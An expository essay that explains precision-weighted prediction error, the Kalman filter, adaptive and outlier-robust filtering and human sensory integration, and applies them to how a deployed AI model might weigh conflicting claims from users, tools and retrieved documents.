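# Weighting AI inputs by estimated reliability: precision-weighted prediction error, the Kalman filter and untrusted sources

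## The weighting rule in the brain and in the Kalman filter

A deployed AI model, meaning one that people use inside a working product, usually works from text that several parties wrote. The product's developer supplies standing instructions. The user makes requests and claims, and some of the claims may be false. Tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a calculator, a company database or a web browser, return outputs. Many products also run a search and add the texts it finds, called retrieved documents, to the model's input. All of this reaches the model in one stream. For example, a travel assistant might read in the user's message that a flight leaves at six, on a retrieved web page that it leaves at seven, and in the output of an airline's database that it leaves at half past six. It has to decide how much each source should affect its answer.

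The weighting rule in this section concerns only what a model should believe, not which instructions it should obey. It therefore doesn't address prompt injection, in which a model treats text inside a document or tool output as an instruction. Someone who writes a web page can try to steer a model this way, but a false departure time on the page can do harm without any instruction attached.

Engineers have had such a rule for a simpler version of the problem since Rudolf Kálmán published his filter in 1960. The Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of something nobody can observe exactly, such as the position of a spacecraft, and corrects it with each noisy measurement. The Apollo navigation computer ran one. Predictive coding, an influential theory of the brain, describes perception in nearly the same way. In both, the current belief is corrected using the prediction error, which is the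 difference between what a source reports and what it was expected to report. The size of the correction depends on the signal's estimated reliability.

### The Kalman update in one variable

Take a single number, the temperature of a room. The current estimate is x. Its prior variance, P, is the squared error one would expect of x before the new report arrives. A thermometer now reports y, and its noise variance, R, is the expected squared error of its reports. The prediction error, which engineers call the innovation, is y − x. The filter adds a fraction K of it to the estimate:

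new estimate = x + K(y − x)

This fraction is the gain. At K = 0 the report changes nothing, and at K = 1 it replaces the old estimate altogether.

Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, derive the best value of K in a few lines. The new estimate is the same thing as the mixture (1 − K)x + Ky. If the errors in x and y are uncorrelated, the expected squared error of the mixture is

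V(K) = (1 − K)²P + K²R

The derivative of V with respect to K is −2(1 − K)P + 2KR, which equals zero when

K = P / (P + R)

The second derivative is positive, so this K minimizes V. Substituting it into V gives the new variance, (1 − K)P, which equals PR/(P + R).

The same result looks simpler in terms of precision, the inverse of a variance. The two precisions add, so the new estimate has precision 1/P + 1/R. The estimate itself is an average of x and y in which each counts in proportion to its precision:

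new estimate = (x/P + y/R) / (1/P + 1/R)

The new variance is smaller than both P and R, so even a poor thermometer improves a good estimate, provided R is right. Pei and colleagues call this paradoxical, since most people would instinctively keep the better instrument and ignore the other.

Suppose the prior estimate is 20 degrees with P = 4, and the thermometer reads 26. The prediction error is 6 degrees. What happens next depends on the thermometer:

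| | Poor thermometer | Good thermometer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise variance R | 12 | 4/3 |
| Precision 1/R | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| Gain K | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| New estimate | 21.5 | 24.5 |
| New variance | 3 | 1 |

The reading is the same in both columns, and the estimates end up three degrees apart because of R alone.

The formula for the new variance does not include the reading. If the poor thermometer had reported 260 degrees, the estimate would have jumped to 80, but the stated variance would still have been 3. A person who saw that reading would suspect the thermometer was broken. In the basic filter, R is a fixed input, and revising it based on past errors requires a separate procedure.

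The first reading from the poor thermometer reduced the estimate's variance P to 3, so the gain for a second reading is 3/15, or 0.2, and for a third it is one sixth. The prior precision of 1/4 is three times the thermometer's 1/12, so the prior counts for as much as three readings, and each new reading shares the weight with the prior and all earlier readings. If the temperature can drift, the full filter also has a prediction step, which adds variance between readings. With an added variance of 1 per step, P returns from 3 to 4 each time and the gain stays at 0.25.

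When a Kalman filter estimates several quantities at once, matrices replace the variances, and a measurement of one quantity can correct the estimate of another. In an example from Pei and colleagues, the filter tracks a falling object using measurements of its speed but not its distance. With the variances they choose, the first speed reading gets a gain of about 0.91 on speed. Each metre per second of prediction error also moves the distance estimate by 0.25 metres, because the filter treats errors in speed and distance as correlated. A source can therefore shift beliefs about things it did not report on.

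### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a way to compress data. A video signal takes less capacity if the transmitter sends only the difference between each frame and the frame the receiver could predict. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper. Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs applied it to the retina in 1982. Neighbouring points of an image tend to be about equally bright, so a cell needs to signal less if it sends only the difference between its own point and the surroundings. In 1992 David Mumford extended the scheme to the whole cortex. He proposed that higher areas send down a template of what they expect and lower areas send back the difference between the template and their input.

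Mumford ran no simulations, but in 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a small simulated network that reproduced a puzzling behavior of some cells in the visual cortex. These cells fire for a bar that ends just outside the patch of the scene they respond to, but not for one that continues farther. This should not happen if cells simply detect features in their own patch, as the older view held. In Rao and Ballard's network, the higher level predicts that the bar continues, so a bar that stops short produces a prediction error.

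Their model had no precisions, as Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) point out in *Predictive Coding*. Karl Friston added them between 2003 and 2008, when he recast the model as approximate Bayesian inference, a way of revising probabilities in light of evidence. In Friston's version, each prediction error is multiplied by its precision, the inverse of its variance, to give the precision-weighted prediction error. Brown and Friston (2013), in *The functional anatomy of attention*, define this for each level of the cortex as the level's activity minus the prediction from the level above, all multiplied by the precision. For the thermometer it is (y − x)/R, which is 0.5 for the poor instrument and 4.5 for the good one.

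The evidence for prediction errors in the brain is broad. *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation* (den Ouden, Kok and de Lange, 2012) reviews experiments in which listeners who expect a rising series of tones show a distinctive response when a tone repeats. The sensory cortex also responds when an expected stimulus fails to arrive, which is hard to explain without a prediction because there is no stimulus to respond to. Neither finding shows that the brain scales its errors by reliability.

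In the best-known proposal about that scaling, Feldman and Friston suggested in 2010 that attention is the brain's setting of precision, so that attending to a place means expecting reliable signals from it. Their test case was the Posner task, in which an arrow tells people where a target will probably appear and sometimes points the wrong way. Brown and Friston ran the task with fourteen people while recording the magnetic fields of their brains. For targets on the left, reactions took about 333 milliseconds after a correct arrow and 355 after a misleading one. The researchers then fitted a model of cortical circuits to the recordings and compared versions with and without changes in the responsiveness of the cells thought to carry prediction errors. The comparison made it almost certain that such changes contributed. But all the versions were variants of one predictive-coding circuit,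 so the study is much stronger evidence that responsiveness changed than that the change reflects an estimate of reliability.

Millidge and colleagues doubt that precision and attention are the same. If the brain learns precision from the variance of its inputs, a strobe light has low precision and a steady block of bright colour has high precision, but both draw attention. Attention can also shift faster than the slow learning that usually sets precisions in these models. People also attend to things because they are relevant to a task, which has little to do with how noisy those things are.

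Language models can also give heavy weight to text that is relevant but unreliable. Most current language models use a network design called the transformer, which has components called attention heads. Friston and Parr cite work that treats these heads as estimates of precision or of the Kalman gain. The comparison is about mathematical form. A head can weight a passage heavily because the passage helps predict the next word, whether or not it is true.

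### How close the two accounts are

Predictive coding and Kalman filtering minimise the same function when the quantities depend on each other linearly and the noise is Gaussian (follows the bell curve), but they reach the minimum in different ways. Several papers by Friston and co-workers describe the two methods as equivalent. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Neural Kalman Filtering* that this is false if taken strictly.

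For the thermometer that function is

(y − m)²/(2R) + (m − x)²/(2P)

where m is the candidate for the new estimate. The first term penalises distance from the reading and the second penalises distance from the prior. The Kalman filter solves for the best m in one step, by the formula for K. Predictive coding starts from a guess and moves m a little at a time in proportion to

(y − m)/R − (m − x)/P

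which is one precision-weighted prediction error minus another. With the poor thermometer and a start at 20, the pull toward the reading is 6/12 = 0.5 and the pull back toward the prior is zero. At 21.5 the pulls are 4.5/12 and 1.5/4, both 0.375, and the movement stops at the Kalman answer. In a simulated tracking task, Millidge and colleagues found that five such steps came almost exactly to the filter's estimate and that two were often good enough.

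The step-by-step version is appealing as a theory of the brain because it needs only sums and products that nearby nerve cells could plausibly compute, with no explicit gain. It also extends to nonlinear relationships, where the plain Kalman filter does not apply.

### Precision is not the gain

Writers on the brain often treat precision and gain as the same quantity. Friston and Parr write of "sensory precision or Kalman gain", and describe the gain as the ratio of the precision of sensory errors to the precision of errors about the state. Brown and Friston also alternate between the two words, but by gain they mostly mean how responsive a nerve cell is, which differs from the Kalman gain.

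In the Kalman filter, the gain is the source's share of the total precision, (1/R)/(1/P + 1/R). For the good thermometer this share is 0.75, which equals the thermometer's precision only because the total precision happens to be 1. Using the ratio of the two precisions (0.75/0.25 = 3) as the gain would instead move the estimate to 38 degrees. The gain in this example also has no units, so converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change it, although the conversion divides the precision by 3.24.

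The poor thermometer's precision was 1/12 at every reading, but its gain fell from 1/4 to 1/5 to 1/6. If the initial estimate of the temperature had been very uncertain, say with P = 100, the same thermometer's first gain would have been 0.89.

A model therefore needs an estimate of its own uncertainty, as well as of a source's reliability, to decide how much weight to give the source. A mediocre web page should barely change the model's answer on a subject where the model already has good information, but should supply most of the answer where it has none. The model is also least able to detect errors in the page in that second case.

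### What the filter assumes

The proof that the gain P/(P + R) is the best one rests on these conditions:

1. Whoever runs the filter knows how the quantity changes between reports and how a report depends on it.
2. They know R, and the uncertainty of the starting estimate.
3. The errors average zero.
4. The errors are independent of one another and of the error in the current estimate.
5. The source does not react to the filter.

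The list leaves out Gaussian noise, and the literature seems to disagree about whether it belongs there. *Goggin's corrected Kalman Filter* (2025), typical of one side, calls the filter optimal when the noise is Gaussian and suboptimal otherwise. *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter* (Uhlmann and Julier, 2022) calls the Gaussian requirement a misconception and the filter optimal without it. The dispute goes away if "optimal" means optimal among linear estimators, which are rules that take a weighted sum of estimate and report. Among those, the filter has the smallest expected squared error whatever the shape of the noise. Pei and colleagues explain that it needs Gaussian noise to beat every other unbiased rule as well. The variance alone doesn't give exact probabilities, but it does if the noise and the starting uncertainty are both Gaussian. An estimate of 21.5 with variance 3 then means a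 95% chance that the temperature lies between about 18.1 and 24.9.

This matters for sources that are usually right and occasionally absurd. Suppose a thermometer's error variance is 1 in nine reports out of ten and 111 in the tenth. Its overall error variance, R, is 12, so the filter applies a gain of 0.25 to every report. The ideal gain would be 0.8 for an ordinary report and about 0.03 for a bad one. A nonlinear rule could approximate that by giving substantial weight to a reading of 26 and ignoring one of 260. The Kalman filter can't do this because its correction grows in proportion to the prediction error, without limit. *Optimally (Distributional-)Robust Kalman Filtering* (2010) identifies this as the reason outliers do so much damage. Errors in web pages and databases seem likely to resemble this thermometer's more than bell-shaped noise.

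These conditions can fail in ordinary ways. An accurate thermometer that reports in Fahrenheit can ruin an estimate in Celsius, because the filter's model of what the report means is wrong. A document about a different flight with the same number can mislead the travel assistant for the same reason. If a thermometer always reads six degrees too high, its errors do not average zero. As readings accumulate, the estimate moves toward the wrong temperature while the stated variance shrinks toward zero.

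Underestimating the noise variance R does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose the true noise variance is 12 and the filter uses 4/3. The gain is then 0.75 and the stated variance is 1, but the real expected squared error is 0.25² × 4 + 0.75² × 12 = 7, which is worse than ignoring the thermometer and keeping the prior's 4. If the true value is 4/3 and the filter assumes 12, the estimate is less accurate than it could have been, but its real expected squared error is about 2.3, still below the stated variance of 3. Uhlmann and Julier count the filter's ability to work with such cautious upper bounds among its practical strengths, since nobody ever knows a sensor's error variance exactly.

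Independence is harder to ensure for text than for instruments. (Pei and colleagues need only uncorrelated errors, a somewhat weaker condition.) Nine independent readings of 26 from the poor thermometer would justify an estimate of 24.5 with variance 1, the same as one reading from the good one. Nine web pages that copied a single report justify only an estimate of 21.5 with variance 3. Even if each page is exactly as reliable as the filter assumed, a filter that treats the copies as nine separate sources computes an estimate of 24.5 with variance 1, while its real expected squared error is again 7.

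The condition that the source does not react to the estimate is rarely stated explicitly. In the derivation by Pei and colleagues, it follows from the assumption that measurement noise is uncorrelated with the starting estimate and with every disturbance to the system, which guarantees that each new error is uncorrelated with the current estimate. A thermometer meets this condition because it has no access to the estimate. A person who wants the model's estimate to be 26 can find out that it is currently 20, work out roughly what gain the model applies, and choose a report to suit. The error in that report is then no longer a draw from a fixed distribution, and an R measured on the source's earlier, honest reports does not describe it.

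## How reliability is estimated from past errors

The Kalman filter needs a value for R, the noise variance of each source, and so far we have assumed that R is known. A manufacturer can measure R for a thermometer, but the thermometer can later deteriorate, and nobody publishes a figure for a web page. The usual solution is to estimate R from the source's past errors.

### Averaging squared prediction errors

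A prediction error, y − x, combines the thermometer's error with the error in the current estimate. If the two are uncorrelated, their variances add:

expected value of (y − x)² = P + R

An adaptive Kalman filter averages the squared prediction errors over a window of recent readings, then subtracts the prior variance P to estimate the measurement noise variance R. For the poor thermometer in a room whose temperature drifts by a variance of 1 between readings, P is 4 before each reading and R is 12. The squared prediction errors therefore average 16 in the long run, and subtracting 4 recovers the 12.

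Estimating R this way takes a fair amount of data. With Gaussian noise, the average of n squared errors has a standard deviation of (P + R)√(2/n). This is about 4 for thirty readings, so the filter could easily estimate R as 8 or 16. For five readings it is about 10, and the estimate of R can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. A longer window gives a steadier estimate but takes longer to reflect a thermometer's failure.

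The calculation is also circular, because the filter computes P using its current value of R. If it starts with R = 4/3 for the poor thermometer, it follows each reading too closely, which makes its own estimate worse, and it computes a P of only 1.8. The squared prediction errors average 18, so the first correction sets R to 16.2. Repeating the procedure gives 11.5, and then 12.1. R settles near its true value because the filter uses the correct value for how much the room's temperature drifts.

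### A filter for sensors that suddenly get worse

A camera that tracks people accurately in daylight may do badly in smoke or fog, and no one can test it in every condition beforehand. *Performance Analysis of Linear Estimators with Unknown Changes in Sensors Characteristics* (Bopardikar, Speranzon and colleagues, 2013) studies a way to protect an existing Kalman filter against such changes in sensor accuracy by adding two stages, one that estimates R and one that rejects suspect readings.

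The first stage uses the manufacturer's R until it has a full window of readings, then computes R from the window. The published algorithm uses a variant of the formula above. It averages the squared differences between the readings and their updated estimates, then adds the updated variance. For the poor thermometer, the two parts are 9 and 3, which again add up to 12. This version can't produce a negative R.

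The second stage, called gating, compares each prediction error with the size expected from P and R. For the poor thermometer, the expected variance is 16, so the standard deviation is 4 degrees. With an estimate of 20 and a threshold of three standard deviations, the gate accepts a reading of 26 and rejects one of 260. Accepted readings go to the third stage, the ordinary Kalman update.

Rejected readings still count in the estimate of R. When a sensor deteriorates, the gate at first excludes most of its readings. Their large errors then raise R, which widens the gate, and the filter accepts the sensor's readings again with a much smaller gain.

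The main theorem concerns a single sensor whose noise variance jumps once, by an unknown factor, while it measures a quantity that tends to return to a fixed level. During the first window after the jump, the expected squared error stays below a fixed bound, which depends partly on how often bad readings pass the gate. After that, the bound falls to the error of a Kalman filter that had used the correct new R all along. But the proof assumes that the estimate of R reaches its true value within one window. Bopardikar and colleagues found that this roughly held in their simulations but did not prove it, so the hardest part of the problem, whether the filter will learn R in time, remains open.

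In one simulation, the sensor's noise variance, R, rose from 1 to 1,000, and the filter estimated R from a window of 30 readings. By the standard formulas, the expected squared error would rise from 0.6 to about 411 if the filter kept the old R, to 5.1 if it used the correct new R, and to 5.3 if it ignored the sensor. Almost all of the benefit therefore comes from no longer relying on the sensor, and a rough estimate of R is enough for that. The simulated error, averaged over 100 runs, sometimes exceeded the theoretical bound because the estimate of R kept fluctuating.

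Bopardikar and colleagues also simulated ten sensors, some of which became five times noisier. Here the theoretical upper bound is the error that would result from discarding every deteriorated sensor. The full filter's error sometimes exceeded this bound because the filter was also re-estimating R for the sensors that still worked, and those estimates fluctuated too. When they supplied the exact R for the working sensors, the error stayed within the bounds.

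### Reliability weighting in human perception

The best-known evidence that people weight their senses by reliability is from *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002). Four people judged the height of a ridge about 55 millimetres tall. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it between thumb and index finger through a device that simulated a solid object. Ernst and Banks made vision less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, at four levels of noise.

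The researchers first tested each sense alone, asking people which of two ridges was taller. By touch, people could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the ridge's height. By sight, they could detect a difference of 4% without added noise and 20% with the most noise. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviation of each sense's error, so the researchers could use them to predict how much weight vision should get when people use both senses: about 0.82 without noise and 0.15 with the most noise.

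Ernst and Banks then let people see and feel the ridge together, and secretly made the two heights differ by up to 6 millimetres. People perceived a height between the two, which moved from the seen height toward the felt height as the visual noise increased, much as predicted. They also detected smaller differences in height with both senses than with either alone, as expected if they were combining the two.

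None of the four participants noticed the conflicts, which never exceeded 11% of the height. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the conflict between two senses is large. Ernst and Banks expected that people might then discount one sense, which would resemble gating.

Later work found a less exact match for sight and hearing. In the preregistered study *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) asked 36 people to locate flashes and sounds. Combining the senses reduced the variance of people's judgments by about as much as the rule predicts, but people gave vision more weight than its reliability justified. One explanation in the literature is that people have learned from everyday life that sight usually locates things better than hearing. Another, suggested by Meijer and colleagues,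 is that people were unsure whether the flash and the sound came from the same place.

It is also unclear how much these weights depend on past errors. In Ernst and Banks's experiment, the noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have judged the reliability of what they saw within the one second that each ridge was visible. People can see that an image is blurry without any record of earlier mistakes.

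Beierholm, Rohe and colleagues (2020), in *Using the past to estimate sensory uncertainty*, found that people judge how reliable a visual signal is from past signals as well as the current one. Their participants located sounds while watching a cloud of dots whose spread changed gradually. At the same spread, people relied more on the dots while the spread was growing, when recent clouds had been clearer, than while it was shrinking. In all four experiments, models that used past signals fitted the responses better than one that used only the current signal. A cloud shown four or five seconds earlier had only about 5% of the influence of the current one.

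Garbled text or obvious contradictions are signs that a web page may be unreliable, much as blur is for an image. But a false departure time can look exactly like a true one, and then only the source's track record or an independent check can help tell them apart.

### Estimating how fast the world changes

The gain also depends on P, which depends on how much variance the filter adds between readings. In the drifting room, that amount was fixed at 1. The hierarchical Gaussian filter, which Christoph Mathys and colleagues introduced in 2011, instead estimates this added variance, known as volatility. Weber, Waade and colleagues (2023) describe a more general version in *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*.

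In its simplest form the model has two levels. The lower level tracks the temperature and the higher level tracks a quantity v that determines the volatility:

variance added between readings = exp(κv + ω)

Here ω sets the baseline variance, and κ determines how strongly v affects the variance. The exponential keeps the variance positive. Because v can drift, the model allows for periods of low and high variance.

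The model adds this variance before each reading and then corrects the temperature as the Kalman filter does. It then compares the squared prediction error with its expected size. If the error is larger than expected, v increases, which raises P and the gain for the next reading. In the drifting room, for example, if a run of large errors raises the added variance from 1 to 9, P rises from 4 to 12 and the poor thermometer's gain rises from 0.25 to 12/24, or 0.5.

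The adaptive Kalman filter described above would respond to the same run of errors by raising R and lowering the gain. Both responses are reasonable, but they start from opposite assumptions. The original hierarchical Gaussian filter holds R fixed and attributes large errors to change in the world, while the adaptive filter holds the volatility fixed and attributes them to noise in the source. The version by Weber and colleagues can also include a higher-level belief about R, so a single model can allow for both explanations.

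Psychologists call the gain a learning rate, and several experiments have found that people raise theirs when the world becomes more changeable. Researchers mostly use the hierarchical Gaussian filter to describe such behavior, fitting its parameters to each person's choices. A good fit shows that people learn roughly as the model does, but the brain could produce the same choices in another way.

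The large majority of artificial neural networks based on predictive coding fix every precision at 1 instead of estimating it from past errors, according to *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026). The networks in that paper do compute precisions, but the researchers switched off the volatility mechanism in their main tests of speed and accuracy, so the size of a prediction error had no effect on the precisions.

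### How neurons might estimate precision

In *Uncertainty-modulated prediction errors in cortical microcircuits*, Wilmes, Petrovici and colleagues propose that the brain could scale prediction errors by precision using two types of inhibitory cell in the upper layers of the cortex. In their model, somatostatin cells subtract the prediction (x) from the input (y), and parvalbumin cells divide the result by the expected variance (R). The neurons that receive both kinds of inhibition then signal the precision-weighted prediction error, (y − x)/R.

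In their simulation, a mouse hears a tone and then feels a touch of varying strength on its whiskers. The parvalbumin cells receive the difference between the actual and the average touch, and their response is roughly the square of that difference. The connection from the tone to these cells adjusts until the tone alone makes them fire in proportion to the average squared difference, which is the variance. The synapse therefore averages squared errors, as the engineers' method does. Each tone has its own connection, so one cell can store a different variance for each tone. When touches had a standard deviation of 0.4 after one tone and 0.8 after another, the cells learned to fire about four times as much for the second tone.

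These results come from simulations. In its published assessment of the paper, the journal eLife called the model compelling but noted that it depends on many assumptions and has not been compared directly with data. Wilmes and colleagues cite recordings that fit the model, such as those of inhibitory neurons in macaques that fire more in uncertain periods, but nobody made those recordings to test it. In other circuits, somatostatin cells can divide and parvalbumin cells can subtract, the reverse of their roles in the model. The model also covers only noise, not change in the world. Wilmes and colleagues suggest that a third type of cell might raise the learning rate when the world changes, but they did not simulate this.

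Several of the same researchers also developed a related theory. In *Confidence and second-order errors in cortical circuits*, Granier, Petrovici and colleagues (2024) propose that the cortex computes a second kind of error, equal to half the difference between the expected and the actual squared prediction error. This second error averages zero only when the expected variance is right, so the brain could use it to correct its estimates of precision. But in this theory, somatostatin cells in the upper layers carry the expected uncertainty, and parvalbumin cells measure the size of the current error. Overlapping groups of researchers assign these roles to different cells, which suggests that existing recordings do little to show which cells play which role.

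Some researchers doubt that any neuron needs to represent precision. Ernst and Banks describe how the weighting could arise without it. Suppose many neurons each respond most to a particular height. A clear view of the ridge produces a narrow peak of activity across these neurons, and a noisy view produces a broad one. If the brain multiplies the pattern from vision by the pattern from touch, the combined peak lies closer to the narrower of the two, so the more reliable sense gets more weight without the brain calculating a variance. Others hold that the brain represents uncertainty only in the higher areas that make decisions. Experiments on behavior can't easily separate these views, since they all predict that people rely more on the clearer signal.

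Another proposal is that chemicals such as acetylcholine and dopamine set precision across large parts of the brain. In *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions*, Lao-Rodríguez, Cacciato-Salcedo and Malmierca (2026) review the evidence for it. In the auditory cortex, for instance, acetylcholine strengthens responses to unexpected sounds but does not affect how responses weaken when a sound repeats. This would be expected if acetylcholine raised the precision of prediction errors, though it might strengthen those responses for another reason. The review accepts that no single biological measure captures precision directly, and warns that the theory becomes hard to refute when researchers infer a patient's precision from the same symptoms that precision is supposed to explain.

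### What a large error can mean

A large prediction error may mean that the source is bad, that the prior belief was wrong, or that the world has changed. The right response differs in each case, and the size of the error doesn't reveal which one applies.

Noise and change are the easiest of these to separate. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, point out that both make observations more variable but that they have opposite effects on how successive observations relate. The two rooms below have been constructed so that the readings jump around by the same amount on average:

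| | Noisy thermometer, stable room | Accurate thermometer, changeable room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise variance R | 12 | 1 |
| Variance added between readings | 1 | 23 |
| Variance of the jump from one reading to the next | 25 | 25 |
| Correlation between successive jumps | −0.48 | −0.04 |
| Best gain | 0.25 | 0.96 |

After a high reading, the next one tends to fall back in the first room, where the high reading was usually a fluke, and to stay high in the second, where the room has usually warmed up. A learner with enough readings can use this difference to estimate both variances. Piray and Daw's model does so in simulation by tracking many possible combinations of the two and favoring those that fit the data. When they disable its estimate of one variance, the model attributes that variability to the other. A learner that can't detect noise therefore wrongly raises its gain when a source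 gets noisier.

People seem to make a milder version of this mistake. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) had 70 people choose repeatedly between two shapes that brought wins and losses of varying size. The researchers varied noise and volatility separately, and people could tell them apart only by the order of the outcomes. Participants learned faster when volatility was high, as they should. Noise had no consistent effect, and when volatility was low, more noise made people learn faster instead of slower. Given the same outcomes, an ideal statistical learner correctly sped up with volatility and slowed down with noise. It behaved much more like the participants when the researchers made its estimates of noise and volatility coarser, which suggests that people track both but often confuse them. Earlier studies had found that people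 adjust correctly to noise, but Pulcu and Browning say the tasks in those studies either stated the noise level or made it obvious.

The order of the errors helps less when the prior belief is wrong. Suppose a filter estimates 20 degrees with P = 1, but the room is really at 30 and the good thermometer, with R = 4/3, gives readings around 30. The squared prediction errors average about 101. An adaptive filter that attributes them all to noise sets R to about 100, and its gain drops to 0.01. It now treats an accurate thermometer as nearly worthless because the readings are far from a wrong estimate to which it assigned a low variance. With such a low gain, it will take a very long time to correct that estimate.

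A careful engineer would notice that something is wrong because the errors are all positive, whereas noise would produce errors in both directions. But a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high in a room at 20 would produce exactly the same errors. If the filter had followed that thermometer from the start, its estimate would have settled near 30, the prediction errors would average zero, and the estimate of R would come out at the correct 4/3. Past prediction errors measure how consistent a source is with the filter's beliefs, which may have come from that same source.

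Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the series of errors. The engineer could put the thermometer in melting ice, which is at 0 degrees. A second thermometer would help if its errors were independent of the first one's, though with only two, a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Without such a check, the engineer has to assume that something is stable. For instance, if the room's temperature can't have changed much in a minute, a ten-degree jump in that time must be a measurement error.

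The travel assistant often has less evidence than the thermometer's owner, because it may see a particular web page only once. Suppose it has learned from an old timetable that a flight leaves at 6:30, but the page lists 7:00. The page may be wrong, the old timetable may have been wrong, or the airline may have moved the flight. With only one error, the assistant can't compute an average or look for a pattern in the order of errors to tell which explanation is right. The airline's database could resolve the question, but only if the assistant has some reason to think the database is accurate besides its agreement with what the assistant already believes.

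## Applying the rule to claims in text

Suppose the travel assistant reads one page that gives a flight's departure as 6:30 and another that gives 7:00. A Kalman filter that gave the pages equal weight would estimate 6:45, when no flight leaves. Averaging works for temperatures because an estimate one degree off is still useful. Most claims in text are either right or wrong, so the assistant has to assign a probability to each possible answer. The counterpart of precision is then source accuracy, r, the probability that a source's claim is right.

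### From precision to evidence weight

Take a question with K possible answers, one of them right, and a source that names answer A. If A is right, the source names it with probability r. If another answer is right, the source errs with probability 1 − r. When its errors fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong answers, it names A in that case with probability (1 − r)/(K − 1). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of A, which are p/(1 − p) for a belief p, by the ratio of these two probabilities:

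new odds = old odds × (K − 1)r/(1 − r)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log((K − 1)r/(1 − r))

The last term is the report's evidence weight. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses the four-option version, log(3r/(1 − r)), as a benchmark for language models. The two small models compared with this benchmark differed widely from it.

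With four options and nothing else to go on, the belief in each is 0.25, which is odds of 1/3. A source with r = 0.7 multiplies those odds by 7, and odds of 7/3 are a belief of 0.7. A source with r = 0.25 is no better than a random guess and multiplies them by 1. The table uses natural logarithms:

| Source accuracy r | Evidence weight | A belief of 0.25 becomes | A belief of 0.9 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
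| 0.95 | 4.04 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 0.7 | 1.95 | 0.7 | 0.984 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | −1.10 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

Evidence weight has the same role here as precision. It depends on the source and the number of options but not on the prior belief, and the weights of independent reports add. The prior does affect how far the belief moves, just as it affects the gain in the Kalman filter.

The two versions differ when sources disagree. In the Kalman filter, every reading shrinks the stated variance, even one that contradicts all earlier ones, whereas a contradiction between claims raises the uncertainty again. If one source with r = 0.7 names the first of four options and an equally accurate source then names the second, the belief in the first option rises from 0.25 to 0.7 and then falls to 0.44, the same as for the second.

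The formula also holds only if errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, and in text they often aren't. Suppose an airline has moved a flight and many pages still show the old time. In the worst case, every wrong page shows the old time. A page with r = 0.7 that shows it then multiplies that time's odds against each alternative by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, instead of 7. The belief in the old time rises from 0.25 to only 0.44. The page is right as often as before, but its answer is weaker evidence because every wrong page would give the same one.

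### Sources that do worse than chance

When r is below 1/K, the evidence weight is negative, so a report of an answer makes that answer less likely. Precision can't be negative because it is the inverse of a variance, so the lowest weight a Kalman filter can give a thermometer reading is zero, which means ignoring it.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe an instrument with the ends of its scale swapped, so that it reads "hot" when it is cold. On a yes-or-no question, a source with r = 0.2 is as informative as one with r = 0.8, provided the reader reverses its answers. Reversal gives less information when there are more options. A source that is always wrong about a four-option question rules out only the answer it gives, leaving the other three at 1/3 each.

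Whether a model should ever give a source negative weight, treating its claims as evidence for the opposite, is a practical question. Merdes and colleagues point out that if systematic liars are rare, a rule that doesn't allow for them may produce more accurate beliefs, because it never mistakes an honest source for a liar. A negative weight also works only if the source keeps being wrong in the same way. That is reasonable to assume about a swapped scale, but not about a person who notices that others are reversing what they say.

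### Absurd reports

A reading of 260 degrees from the poor thermometer pulled the Kalman filter's estimate from 20 to 80. *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single bad reading can have an unlimited effect. If one measurement is replaced with a corrupted one, the distance between the two resulting beliefs grows without bound as the corruption grows.

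*A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) attributes the problem to the Gaussian noise model. Gaussian noise almost never produces large errors, so the filter over-adjusts to make the outlier consistent with the model. Distributions with heavier tails allow for large errors. In *Robust Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing Using Student's t Distribution*, Roth, Ardeshiri and colleagues (2017) compare a bell curve with a Student's t distribution that looks much the same near the center. The probability of a value more than three of the bell curve's standard deviations from the center is 0.0027 under the bell curve and 0.044 under the Student's t, and the gap widens rapidly farther out. If the thermometer's errors have heavy tails and the prior belief does not, the best explanation of a reading of 260 is a broken thermometer.

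Engineers have several ways to build this into a filter, and *A Pretrained Model for Bayesian Filtering in Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems* (2026) implements three of them: rejecting readings beyond a threshold, clipping the prediction error at the threshold, and reducing the weight smoothly as the error grows. Clipping is often called Huber-type filtering, after the statistician Peter Huber. The smooth version below uses a formula from Duran-Martin and colleagues, which divides the reading's precision by 1 + (y − x)²/c². All three use a threshold c of 12 degrees, three times the standard deviation of the prediction error. The estimate before each reading is 20:

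| Reading | Kalman filter | Rejection | Clipping | Smooth weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| 50 | 27.5 | 20 | 23 | 21.3 |
| 260 | 80 | 20 | 23 | 20.2 |

Clipping gives an absurd reading as much influence as a surprising one. With the smooth weight, a reading's influence peaks and then fades as the reading becomes more extreme, which is closer to how a sensible person would react. Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that a weighted filter of this kind has bounded influence if the factor multiplying the precision is bounded and falls at least as fast as one over the size of the reading.

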